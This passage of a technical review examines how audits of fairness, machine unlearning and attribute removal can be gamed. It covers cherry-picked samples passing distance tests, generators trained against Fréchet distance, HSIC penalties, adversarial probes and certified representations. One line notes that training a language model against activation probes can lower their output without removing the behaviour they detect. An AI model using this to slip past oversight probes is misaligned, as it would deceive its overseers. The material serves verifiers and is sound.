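| Adult (income over $50,000) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no gain |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A 10% sample is 500 records for Adult and 2,000 for the other datasets. These results are the best of many attempts, which is the relevant measure if a company can draw samples in private until one passes. When an undetected sample existed, the median number of draws needed to find one was four.

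On four of the seven datasets, the company could not get near 0.8 without the tests detecting it, even with the smaller sample. Of the other three, income and travel time started not far below 0.8 and needed only small changes, but bank fraud started at 0.35 and still reached 1.

Only about 1% of decisions in the bank fraud data are positive, so changing a few records can hide a violation. Suppose a sample has 2,000 records in two equal groups, with 15 positive decisions in one group and 5 in the other. The ratio of their positive rates is 0.33. Replacing ten records, only 0.5% of the sample, can give each group 10 positive decisions and raise the ratio to 1. If half of all decisions were positive, the same rise would require changing 25% of the sample. A distance over the whole dataset therefore gives little protection when the violation concerns a rare outcome. Honest samples with so few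 positive decisions also vary a lot, and the tests have to allow for that variation.

Larger samples helped on every dataset, but by very different amounts. Doubling the sample halved the undetected gain on Adult, from 0.24 to 0.12, but barely changed it on the employment dataset. Lafargue and colleagues call sample size the most effective factor a verifier can control.

Using a second distance also helped. Five of the eight constructions kept the Wasserstein distance small by altering records or inventing new ones. On employment, public coverage and bank fraud, the KL-based tests rejected every sample from these five. The altered records contained combinations of values that did not exist in the original data, which makes KL infinite however small the alteration, as with the ages that rose by 0.002. The other three constructions passed more often because they used only real records, either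 changing how often each appeared or substituting one for another. On Adult, the best reweighted version had a KL divergence of 0.02 but a Wasserstein distance of 0.28, while the version that substituted real records kept both small, at 0.03 and 0.06.

Adding a third kind of distance made little difference. When Lafargue and colleagues dropped both MMD tests, the highest undetected ratios hardly changed, except that bank fraud at 20% rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Extra tests can also raise the false alarm rate, which the table doesn't show. If each of seven tests rejects 5% of honest samples, together they reject between 5% and 35%, depending on how much the tests overlap. To keep false alarms at 5%, an authority would have to loosen each test, and more manipulated samples would then pass.

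Stealthily biased sampling did badly against the stronger authority. When Lafargue and colleagues ran this older method on Adult, only 5 of 10,000 samples passed all seven tests, with a best ratio of 0.47. They concede that the comparison is unfair, since the method is designed to reach perfect equality and cannot target a smaller, safer improvement. Still, its earlier success clearly owed a good deal to how little information the detector had.

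The set-up assumes an authority that holds the full dataset, but such an authority can compute the true ratio directly and has no need to judge whether a sample is representative. The distances matter to an auditor who has only some independent reference data, and that auditor would do worse than the table suggests. Where possible, it is better for the verifier to draw the sample itself, as Lafargue and colleagues also recommend. The company then cannot choose the sample, so the verifier does not have to detect that choice afterwards.

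### Training a model to lower a distance

In these studies, the developer chose data but did not change the model. A developer who trains a model to minimise a distance is not limited to a fixed pool of records. Fresh samples also help the verifier less in that case, because the trained model behaves much the same on them. The lesson about using a second distance should carry over better to training, and research on image generators gives some evidence that it does.

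Image generators are usually judged by a Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of a fixed neural network's representations of real and generated images. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) introduced a practical way to train on this distance directly. With the standard network, Inception, the paper's best generator scored 0.72. Real photographs held back from the reference set score 1.68, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs were. People could still tell the difference, and they preferred the real photographs when comparing the two.

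The gap also appeared in distances computed with other networks. The table gives these distances for a smaller generator, as multiples of the distance for real photographs. No training run used the CLIP network.

| Images | Inception distance | CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generator before this training | 1.98 | 23.30 |
| Trained on Inception distance | 0.48 | 21.07 |
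| Trained on Inception and two other networks | 0.56 | 9.81 |

A verifier who accepted any generator whose images were at least as close as real photographs would have passed both trained generators on Inception and rejected both on CLIP. Training on three distances more than halved the one left out, so some of the improvement was real, but the images were still almost ten times as far away as real photographs.

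Optimising one distance harder can also worsen a distance that isn't targeted. *AdvFD* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked a generator as it trained on the Inception distance. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000, that distance fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. A separate test added one learned noise pattern to every image from an unchanged generator. The noise was plainly visible, yet the Inception distance improved from 3.31 to 2.56.

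The developers in these experiments wanted better images and had no violation to hide. The Fréchet distance is also weaker than the five distances defined above, since two different distributions can share the same mean and covariance. A stricter distance would close that gap but would still detect only differences that the fixed network represents. Lafargue and colleagues found the same dependence when they extended their audit to photographs of celebrities. The highest ratio the company could reach undetected depended on both the network that the authority used to compare the images and the network that the company had used to choose them.

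AI agents are starting to optimise unlearning scores too. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning research, includes the task of improving TOFU's KS p-value, starting from a method that scores about 10^−167. Because the agent targets this p-value, a verifier would learn more from a comparison that the agent did not optimise, such as one with differently worded answers and more questions.

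To address this problem, Gao and colleagues let the representation change during training. They train an additional network to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, while training the generator to reduce it. They rescale the representations so that the network cannot increase the distance just by making all its numbers bigger. Compared with training on fixed networks alone, this lowered the average distance across six networks by 38% for one generator and 32% for a larger one. The fixed networks had evidently missed differences that an adapting one could detect, and this is a reason to prefer refitted tests here too.

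## Do dependence measures such as HSIC and mutual information hold up better?

A dependence measure is a distance between the joint distribution of two variables, P_XY, and the product of their marginals, P_X P_Y, which is the distribution they would have if they were independent. It therefore inherits the weaknesses of the distance it uses, which is KL divergence for mutual information and squared MMD for HSIC:

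I(X; Y) = KL(P_XY, P_X P_Y)

HSIC(X, Y) = MMD²(P_XY, P_X P_Y).

With a Gaussian kernel, both are zero only if X and Y are independent. Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data and usually requires training a network. HSIC needs no training. From n pairs of values, the usual estimate is

HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

K is a table of the kernel's similarity scores for every pair of X values, and L is the corresponding table for Y. H subtracts the averages, and Tr adds up the diagonal. The result is large when records with similar X also tend to have similar Y. The Gaussian kernel's similarity score is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two values and σ is the kernel's width.

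### What a weak measure leaves behind

Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X². X determines Y, yet their correlation is zero because Y has the same value at X = −1 and X = 1. If a developer penalised correlation, the penalty would already be at its minimum and would remove none of the 0.918 bits of information that X carries about Y. The table compares this case with Y = X.

| Measure | Y = X | Y = X² |
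|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1.585 bits | 0.918 bits |
| HSIC, kernel width 1 | 0.089 | 0.014 |
| HSIC, kernel width 10 | 0.00004 | 0.00000004 |

HSIC detects Y = X² at either width, but at a width of 10 its value is about 1,200 times smaller than for Y = X. With a kernel this wide, all three values of X look nearly identical, and HSIC is almost proportional to the squared covariance. So although HSIC is zero only under independence, in practice it can behave much like a measure without that property. By a rough calculation, a verifier would need about a hundred times as many records to detect Y = X² at width 10 as at width 1.

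### Training with an HSIC penalty

The closest thing to a direct test of HSIC under training pressure comes from research on model inversion, an attack that reconstructs the faces in a model's training photographs. *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (2022) proposed a defence that penalises HSIC between the input images and the model's representations, and rewards HSIC between the representations and the correct labels. On celebrity photographs, the attack succeeded 31% of the time against a model trained with both terms and 27% of the time against one trained with the reward alone. The penalty was evidently not needed for low leakage, although the model trained without it was less accurate (65% against 76%).

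*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) measured HSIC at four successive layers of face-recognition models. It counted an attack as successful if a separate network identified the right person from the reconstructed image.

| Model | Test accuracy | Attack success | HSIC at the four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.8% | 88.2% | 72, 72, 73, 73 |
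| HSIC penalty, standard weight | 92.8% | 78.0% | 74, 74, 74, 74 |
| HSIC penalty, adjusted weight | 94.0% | 81.5% | 2, 1, 9, 72 |
| TL-DMI, a transfer-learning defence | 91.1% | 19.0% | 72, 73, 73, 73 |

At its standard weight, the penalty did not lower HSIC. At a different weight, it greatly lowered HSIC at three layers, but the attack remained nearly as successful as before. A verifier who required HSIC below 10 at those layers would have passed a model that leaked 81.5% of the time and rejected one that leaked 19% of the time.

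The value of 72 at the last layer also shows that the earlier layers still held the information, despite their low values. A network of this kind computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer cannot contain anything about the image that the earlier one lacked, and mutual information can never rise from one layer to the next. HSIC can rise because it also depends on the distances between activations relative to the kernel's width. In the example above, dividing X by 10 while keeping the width at 1 cuts the HSIC for Y = X from 0.089 to 0.002, and a later layer could reverse this by multiplying by 10. A verifier can remove this particular effect of rescaling by setting the width from the finished model's activations, for instance to the median distance between them.

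HSIC may have been a poor measure of privacy even before anyone trained against it. The attack uses a generator that can already produce realistic faces, and it tries to recover a person's likeness rather than an exact photograph. Torp and colleagues also trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, which it could learn only by memorising. It learned 99.6% of them, but the attack failed. The HSIC experiment therefore shows that a developer can lower HSIC without achieving privacy, but it doesn't show how well HSIC would detect a violation that consists of statistical dependence.

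Distance correlation, another dependence measure, is also zero only when the variables are independent. Researchers have used it as a penalty in split learning, where a user's device runs the first layers of a network and sends the results to a server. *UnSplit* (2021) found that the penalty made the images an attacker could recover less accurate, but an attacker who knew the design of the device's layers could offset much of this effect.

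### Split-half Dependence Evaluation

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, apply HSIC to unlearning without a retrained reference. Each training record shifts the weights, and the weights determine the model's output on every other record. They therefore expect outputs on training records to depend on one another more than outputs on records the model never saw. Their test, Split-half Dependence Evaluation, has four steps:

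1. The verifier splits a set of forgotten records into two random halves and collects the model's activations on both.
2. It pairs up the two halves and computes HSIC, then reshuffles one half and repeats, 200 times in all.
3. It does the same for two reference sets, one of retained records and one of records never used in training.
4. It compares the 200 values from the forgotten records with those from each reference set, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. If they are closer to the values for unseen records, the forgotten records pass.

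Zhang and colleagues first tried this on models retrained without 10% of their data, where they knew which records had been used. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how many of the training sets the test finds with how often it is right when it reports one. There were equal numbers of training and unseen sets, so calling every set a training set would score 0.67.

| Image dataset and network | 400 records | 1,000 records | 2,000 records |
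|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test ranges from nearly perfect to useless, depending on the model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it did much better than plain distances with only 400 records, where Wasserstein distance scored 0.52 and MMD 0.45. With 2,000 records, Wasserstein distance did about as well as the test, scoring 0.98.

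On unlearned models, Split-half Dependence Evaluation detected differences that a membership inference attack missed. The attack's success rate was about 0.3 for both a retrained model and one treated with the unlearning method Unroll, whereas the dependence test passed 94% of the forgotten sets in the retrained model and 4% in the Unroll model. The test also passed 83% of them after random-label unlearning, which fine-tunes the model on wrong labels for the forgotten records. That result is harder to trust because the random-label model still classified 98.6% of the forgotten images correctly, against 93.3% for the retrained model, so it had probably kept some of what it learned from them.

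The reshuffling raises a doubt about what the score measures. HSIC detects dependence from how values are paired, and here the pairs are random. Averaged over all possible reshuffles, the score is about

(1 − a)(1 − b) / n,

where n is the number of records in each half, and a and b are the average kernel similarities within the two halves. This depends only on how spread out the activations are. A trained network separates its training records into classes more cleanly than new ones, which could explain why they score higher without any dependence between records. The paper's appendix does derive a dependence, but it first treats the two halves as independent in order to cancel other terms, and the same step would cancel the term it keeps. The test may still work well, but as another distance between distributions.

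A developer could add the score to its training loss, because HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is differentiable. If the score mostly reflects spread, the developer would only have to give the forgotten records' activations the same spread as those of unseen records, which is much easier than forgetting the records. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method avoids distribution-based criteria, which developers can game by optimising them directly. But they did not train a model against their own score, and no one else appears to have published such an experiment.

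A developer might also disable the test by accident. The signal was weak in models that had trained only briefly. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the F1 score was 0.69 at 10% of training and 0.95 at 80%. One unlearning method, which makes the network sparse, lowered the F1 score to 0.59 on records whose status was known. The test then passed about half of the forgotten sets, roughly what guessing would achieve. A verifier should therefore run the test on known records first, and treat the model as unverified if the test performs poorly on them.

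### Audits based on mutual information

Several audits estimate mutual information by training new networks on the finished model, which makes them refitted tests. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) designed one in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, after showing that tests that measure only outputs are easy to pass. They took an image classifier that was supposed to forget one class and spent 6.2 seconds training it never to choose that class, changing only the last layer. Of the six methods they compared, this one came closest to a model retrained without that class on membership inference, and second closest on a distance between outputs.

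Their audit therefore estimates, at each layer, the mutual information between the representation and whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. It freezes the model up to that layer and trains fresh copies of the remaining layers to tell the two groups apart. The sum over layers gives the Information Difference Index:

IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained).

The index is 0 when the model has as much information as the retrained model, and 1 when it has as much as the original. The retrained model still has some information, because it can partly distinguish a class it never trained on. A developer who pushed the information as low as possible would therefore drive the index below zero. One method scored −0.35, so a verifier should reject values far below zero as well as values far above it.

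On CIFAR-10, many methods that did well on output tests kept most of the information. Random-label unlearning scored 0.83, although it did well on Split-half Dependence Evaluation. One study tested forgetting a whole class and the other tested forgetting random records, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they are a reason not to rely on either one alone.

Jeon and colleagues also built an unlearning method, COLA, to remove information from the representations. Its index score was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet. COLA doesn't minimise the index directly, but its design follows from what the index measures, so this is a mild form of targeting. As a second check, they attached a new last layer and trained it on 2% of the data. COLA's accuracy on the forgotten class stayed about as low as the retrained model's, which was at most 41%, while random-label unlearning recovered to over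 82%. This is better evidence than there is for HSIC so far, though both checks use the same representations, and neither was tested against a developer who trained against it.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the original and unlearned models' representations of the same text. They split the information about membership into a part that only the original model has, which they call unlearned knowledge, and a part that both models share, called residual knowledge:

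I(Y; original) = unlearned knowledge + residual knowledge.

To estimate the residual, they train one simple probe on each model and require the two probes to agree. The better this pair predicts membership, the more information the models share. On TOFU's fictional authors, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were as follows:

| Unlearning method | Residual (bits) | Unlearned (bits) | Sum |
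|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A retrained model had a residual of only 0.002 bits. Across models and methods, the residual also correlated with how well attackers could recover forgotten material (0.45 to 0.71, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a strong membership inference score). However, the sums should all equal the information in the original model, which is the same in every row, and estimation error makes them differ by up to 0.26 bits. The ranking of methods may well be right, but the individual figures are too rough for a strict threshold.

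Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound, so a high residual shows that information remains. They also suggest that a residual near zero could serve as a "robust certificate of unlearning", and that developers could minimise it during unlearning. These two suggestions do not fit together well, because a lower bound can be near zero either when the information is gone or when these particular probes cannot detect it, and training on the estimate rewards both equally. They did not test which of these happens when a developer minimises the estimate.

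An upper bound on mutual information is a safer training target because the true value can't exceed it. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) derived such a bound for removing a sensitive attribute from a representation, and its method matched or beat adversarial training. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) trained new classifiers to recover attributes after this kind of penalty had been applied. The classifiers were less accurate than they were without the penalty, so it had removed some information about the attributes. But for almost all models, the penalty harmed the main task more than adversarial training did.

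### What samples can and cannot establish

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on all lower bounds of this kind, however cleverly anyone computes them. Suppose a method gives a lower bound from N samples that is correct at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. Then, with probability at least 96%, the bound it reports is no higher than

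2 ln N + 5 nats,

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. That is 27 bits for 1,000 samples and 47 bits for a million. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a similar limit as a sample size that has to grow exponentially with the information.

Rare events limit how high a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information can go with a given number of samples. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of never appearing in N samples, yet it can greatly change the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also tried an estimator without this ceiling, which subtracts one estimated entropy from another. It gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles, a value that a guaranteed lower bound could hardly reach with fewer than about 10^17 pairs. But this estimator guarantees neither a lower nor an upper bound, so it can give impossible values, such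 as the −2.4 bits it gave for randomly matched articles.

The ceiling matters to a verifier who wants to prove that a representation contains a lot of information about an image. It does not matter for membership, because a yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. For membership, the verifier has to show that the information is small, which requires an upper bound. For continuous representations and equal numbers of forgotten and unseen records, an upper bound below 1 bit would imply an upper bound below 1 on total variation distance. Hore and Barber proved that samples alone cannot provide such a bound, so the verifier needs further assumptions or some knowledge of how the model produces its representations.

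Even an exact value of mutual information could mislead, because it is an average over records. Goel and colleagues reported 0.002 bits for the retrained Llama model. The value would be the same if a model's outputs revealed the membership of one record in 500 with certainty and nothing about the others.

Refuting independence is much easier. A verifier can shuffle Y against X many times and check whether the real pairing gives a higher HSIC than almost all the shuffled ones. This permutation test keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for any distribution. It doesn't work for conditional independence, which many fairness claims involve. Suppose a company claims that its hiring scores are independent of sex among applicants with the same experience. Men and women in the data may differ in experience, so a verifier who shuffled sex across all applicants could reject the claim even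 if it is true.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test of conditional independence works in general if the variable held fixed is continuous. If every distribution that satisfies the claim fails a test at most 5% of the time, every distribution that violates the claim also fails it at most 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then at most about 1.05, for any sample size and any violation, whether or not the developer trained against the test. Intuitively, no two applicants have exactly the same experience if it is measured finely enough, so tiny differences in experience could always explain an apparent effect of sex.

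A verifier therefore has to make some assumption. It could group applicants into bands of experience and test within each band, which assumes that differences inside a band don't matter. Shah and Peters instead propose predicting both the score and the attribute from experience, then testing whether the two sets of prediction errors have zero covariance. This test controls false alarms if the predictions are accurate enough. But it would miss a relation like Y = X², where the covariance is zero, so a developer who trained against the test could leave such a relation in place.

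Shah and Peters note that the problem becomes testable when the distribution of one variable, given the variable held fixed, is known. A verifier who can query the hiring tool can meet this condition by writing test applications and assigning the applicant's sex at random. Any systematic difference in scores must then come from the tool's use of that entry. The test covers only what the verifier randomises, so the verifier would also have to vary first names and sports clubs to find out whether the tool infers sex from them.

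## What does low probe accuracy show after training to lower it?

A developer that wants to remove an attribute from a model's representations can train the model against a probe for that attribute. If the probe stayed fixed, the encoder (the part of the model that turns an input into a representation) could defeat it without losing any information, as in the earlier example with two coordinates. Developers therefore usually keep training the probe too. This is adversarial representation learning, and the probe used in training is the adversary. The two sides have opposed objectives:

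adversary: minimise L_attribute

encoder and task classifier: minimise L_task − λ × L_attribute.

L_task is the error on the model's main task, L_attribute is the adversary's error in predicting the attribute, and λ is the weight on hiding the attribute. If the adversary were always the best possible classifier, the encoder could raise L_attribute only by removing information about the attribute. But a real adversary learns in small steps while the encoder keeps changing, so accuracy near chance could mean either that the information is gone or that the adversary has not yet adapted to the encoder's latest change.

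### Race, age and gender in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran the experiment that made this problem well known. One of their two datasets had 166,000 training tweets labeled by the writer's race. The label was predicted from the writer's location and words, so it mostly tracked dialect. The other dataset had 160,000 training tweets from a pool of 436 users whose age and gender annotators had looked up. The model's main task was to predict either whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that random guessing would score 50% on every task and attribute.

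After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its representations. The new probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets. For race in the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% and the new probe's was 56.0%. The other combinations followed the same pattern:

| Main task and attribute | New probe after ordinary training | New probe after adversarial training | Main-task accuracy, before and after |
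|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

For race, the training removed 59% of the probe's advantage over guessing in the sentiment task and 39% in the mention task, but for gender it removed only 16%. The adversary's accuracy was close to 50% in all four cases, so it did not distinguish the runs that removed a lot from those that removed little. A verifier who passed any model with adversary accuracy below 55% would have passed all of these models. A model with no trace of the attribute could not pass more often than that, so the likelihood ratio of a pass would be at most 1.

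Race remained partly detectable in the encoder's representations even of the tweets it trained on. When Elazar and Goldberg fitted and tested probes within those tweets, the probes still reached 58% to 64% accuracy. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, a probe for race in the sentiment task scored 59.7%.

They then tried 13 other configurations of the adversary. In the sentiment task, making the adversary larger or changing its weight did not bring the new probe's accuracy on race below 56.0%, and at three times the standard weight it was 60.2%. Using five adversaries lowered it to 54.8%, but with ten, the model could not learn its main task at all. The lowest probe accuracy for gender was 54.1%, again with five adversaries. For age it was 53.2%, at a weight that cut main-task accuracy from 74.7% to 69.0%. When race and sentiment were correlated in the training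 data, the new probe was more accurate with larger adversaries, scoring between 64% and 69%, compared with 61% with the standard adversary and 59% with five.

These trials also show how a developer could target a refitted probe. None of the four standard models would pass a test that required a refitted probe to score below 55%, but at least one of the 14 configurations would pass for each of race in the sentiment task, age, and gender. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so 54.8% is clearly above chance. Some of the improvement was presumably real, but the part that came from choosing the best of many runs on the same tweets would disappear on new ones.

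Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, returned to the mention task in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. They found that the new probe generalised poorly to new tweets from the same source and to other kinds of text, as did a probe for the model without adversarial training. They concluded that the new probe had relied on correlations specific to the original sample. This could happen, for example, because a random split puts tweets by the same few hundred users in both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by identifying users rather than their gender. The criticism applies less clearly to the 59.7% for race, which came from a different task and fresh tweets, but it makes the smaller figures for age and gender doubtful.

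### The same gap in faces, text and mouse genes

*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* is named for models' tendency to learn attributes that their task does not require. It trained new probes after adversarial training on seven datasets, again using the same architecture as the adversary. The last column below gives the share of the probe's advantage over guessing that remained after adversarial training.

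| Attribute | Guessing | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Advantage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, from medical records | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 97% |
| Identity, from faces | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 89% |
| Author, from tweets | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 87% |
| Author, from reviews | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 66% |
| Race, from faces | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 55% |
| Type of scene, from photographs | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 38% |
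| Whether two faces share a photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 8% |

Training removed anywhere from almost none to almost all of the unwanted information. In the last row, though, accuracy on the main task fell from 77% to 52%. The scene classifier lost most of the unwanted information and only about half a percentage point of accuracy. Increasing λ did not reliably improve removal, and it made the new probe more accurate at predicting race from faces and authorship of reviews.

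An earlier evaluation of this kind of training found much less leakage, but the overlearning paper points out that it checked the result with logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary. Even the stronger, refitted probes in the table understated the leak. When the experimenters trained a second network to convert each representation into the form that an ordinary model trained to recognise the attribute would produce, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.4% for race and from 12.6% to 19.7% for scenes. The conversion cannot add information about an image, so the extra accuracy came from information already in the representation.

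Adversarial training can also hide only what the developer thinks to hide and has labels for. When the experimenters trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, probes could still tell four races apart on new faces with 61% to 62% accuracy, about the same as for a classifier trained on all four races. An adversary could not have learned to recognise race from that single-race training set. Hiding an attribute in one layer can also leave it available in others. After adversarial training on the last layer of a face model, a network built on an earlier layer still identified people up to 7.4 percentage points better than one trained from scratch.

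Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same pattern in models that predict a mouse's age from its gene activity. They trained an adversary to predict the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the sample's source study. To make it strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. A logistic regression fitted after training still recovered the attributes better than one fitted to shuffled labels, even though the adversary's error had risen and then levelled off, as if training had succeeded. The regression's accuracy mostly fell as λ rose, though not steadily.

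The logistic regression probe detected information that the adversary missed, even though the adversary had several layers and could in principle have matched this simpler classifier. A more powerful adversary would therefore not necessarily have helped. The more likely explanation is that the encoder kept changing and the adversary was still adjusting to it when training stopped.

### What a refitted probe can establish

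If a refitted probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the attribute, provided the verifier has ruled out other explanations. The verifier should test the probe on people who do not appear in its training data and compare the result with a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Testing it on another sample from a different source would address the problem that Barrett and colleagues found. With these controls, the developer cannot refute the result by showing that its own adversary or other probes failed.

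A probe can successfully predict an attribute that the model does not use. For example, a hiring model's representations might contain information about an applicant's sex even though its final layer ignores it. The verifier could use the probe's success to refute a claim that the developer had removed sex from the representations. Checking a claim about the model's decisions would require another test, such as changing the applicant's stated sex.

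A refitted probe that fails shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much data and this training procedure, did not detect the attribute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives an example from chest X-rays, in which nonlinear probes detected demographic information that linear probes missed. It measures probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

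The demographic AUROC was 0.961 with ordinary training and ranged from 0.521 to 0.771 under three settings of an adversarial ensemble. Only the strongest setting met the paper's criterion on the test data, and it missed the criterion on the development data, so a verifier who saw only the test result would have been too confident. Another method, which adjusted the model's released scores, passed in all three trials, with an AUROC of at most 0.517. However, releasing the scores repeatedly still exposed demographic information, a leak that a probe using one score per patient would never detect.

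### A guarantee against linear probes

Some methods avoid the weakness of a trained adversary by proving that every probe in a class must fail. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, does this for linear probes. Its central result is that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean representation. This holds for convex losses, such as the one that logistic regression minimises.

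A linear probe's average output for a group depends only on the group's mean. With a convex loss, replacing each member's output with the group's average output never raises the group's average loss. If the means are equal, that average output is the same for all groups, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe. If the means differ, a probe with a small weight in the direction of the difference does better than a constant guess.

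LEACE equalises the means with the smallest possible change to the representations, as measured by average squared distance. It replaces each representation x with

x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that are correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, this removes a single direction. No adversary takes part, so there is nothing for the encoder to outrun.

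Groups with equal means can still differ in nonlinear ways, just as the variables in the Y = X² example were related despite having zero correlation. If every member of group A is at 0, while half of group B are at −1 and half at 1, logistic regression does no better than guessing, but a probe that squares the number classifies every member correctly. A linear rule can also beat guessing here, because classification accuracy is not a convex loss. If the groups are the same size, the rule "above 0.5 means group B" is right 75% of the time, though logistic regression would not find it.

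He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much this matters on photographs of celebrities. They applied LEACE to the representations from four widely used image models, for 85 pairs of facial attributes, and fitted three kinds of probe:

| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, scored on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, scored on new faces | 0.538 to 0.554 |
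| Better of a linear and a nonlinear probe, on new faces | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The 0.5 in the first row holds by construction, whatever else the representations contain, so it is not evidence that the attribute is gone. The second row is slightly above chance because LEACE equalises the means of the sample it was fitted to, and the means of new data differ a little. The third row, which He and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear probe, shows that most of the information remained.

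Blocking nonlinear probes as well is much harder. *LEACE* reports that earlier attempts, each based on one type of kernel, did not work well against probes based on another. It conjectures that no practical method can stop every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, which no feasible probe could read. The paper also leaves open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly. In language models, training against a probe on the activations can lower the probe's output without removing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

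### Guarantees against every classifier

An upper bound on total variation distance (TV) also limits the accuracy of nonlinear probes, but samples of continuous data alone are not enough to establish a useful bound. Methods for certified fair representations avoid this problem by restricting the encoder so that the developer or verifier can calculate the best possible adversary instead of training one.

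*Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) uses invertible encoders whose effect on probabilities is known exactly. A developer who knows the probability density of each group's inputs can compute the density of any representation, and from that the distance between the groups. Using the same encoder for both groups would leave this distance unchanged, so each group needs its own, and training brings the two sets of representations together. If the distance falls to 0.1, the approval rates of any classifier built on the representations can differ by at most ten percentage points between the groups.

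This guarantee depends on the input densities, which the developer has to estimate. In the paper's experiments, bounds computed from these estimates also held for adversaries on real data. But a verifier would have to trust or check the density estimate, because a developer could in principle choose one that made the distance look small.

*FARE* (2022) needs no density estimate. It restricts the encoder to a limited number of possible outputs, or cells, by using a decision tree. Everyone who lands in the same cell gets the same representation, so the best adversary simply guesses whichever group is more common there. Suppose a tree has four cells, with these shares of each group:

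| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Group B | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.1. When the groups are equally common, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, or 55%. No neural network can do better, because the cell number is its only input.

A verifier can estimate the shares by counting, and allow for sampling error. By a standard rule of thumb, the estimated TV could be off by about √(K/n), where K is the number of cells and n is the number of records in each group. With 10,000 records per group, that is 0.03 for 10 cells and 0.1 for 100. More cells preserve more detail for the main task but make the certificate looser. The verifier should count records that weren't used to build the tree, since the developer may have fitted the tree to its own sample.

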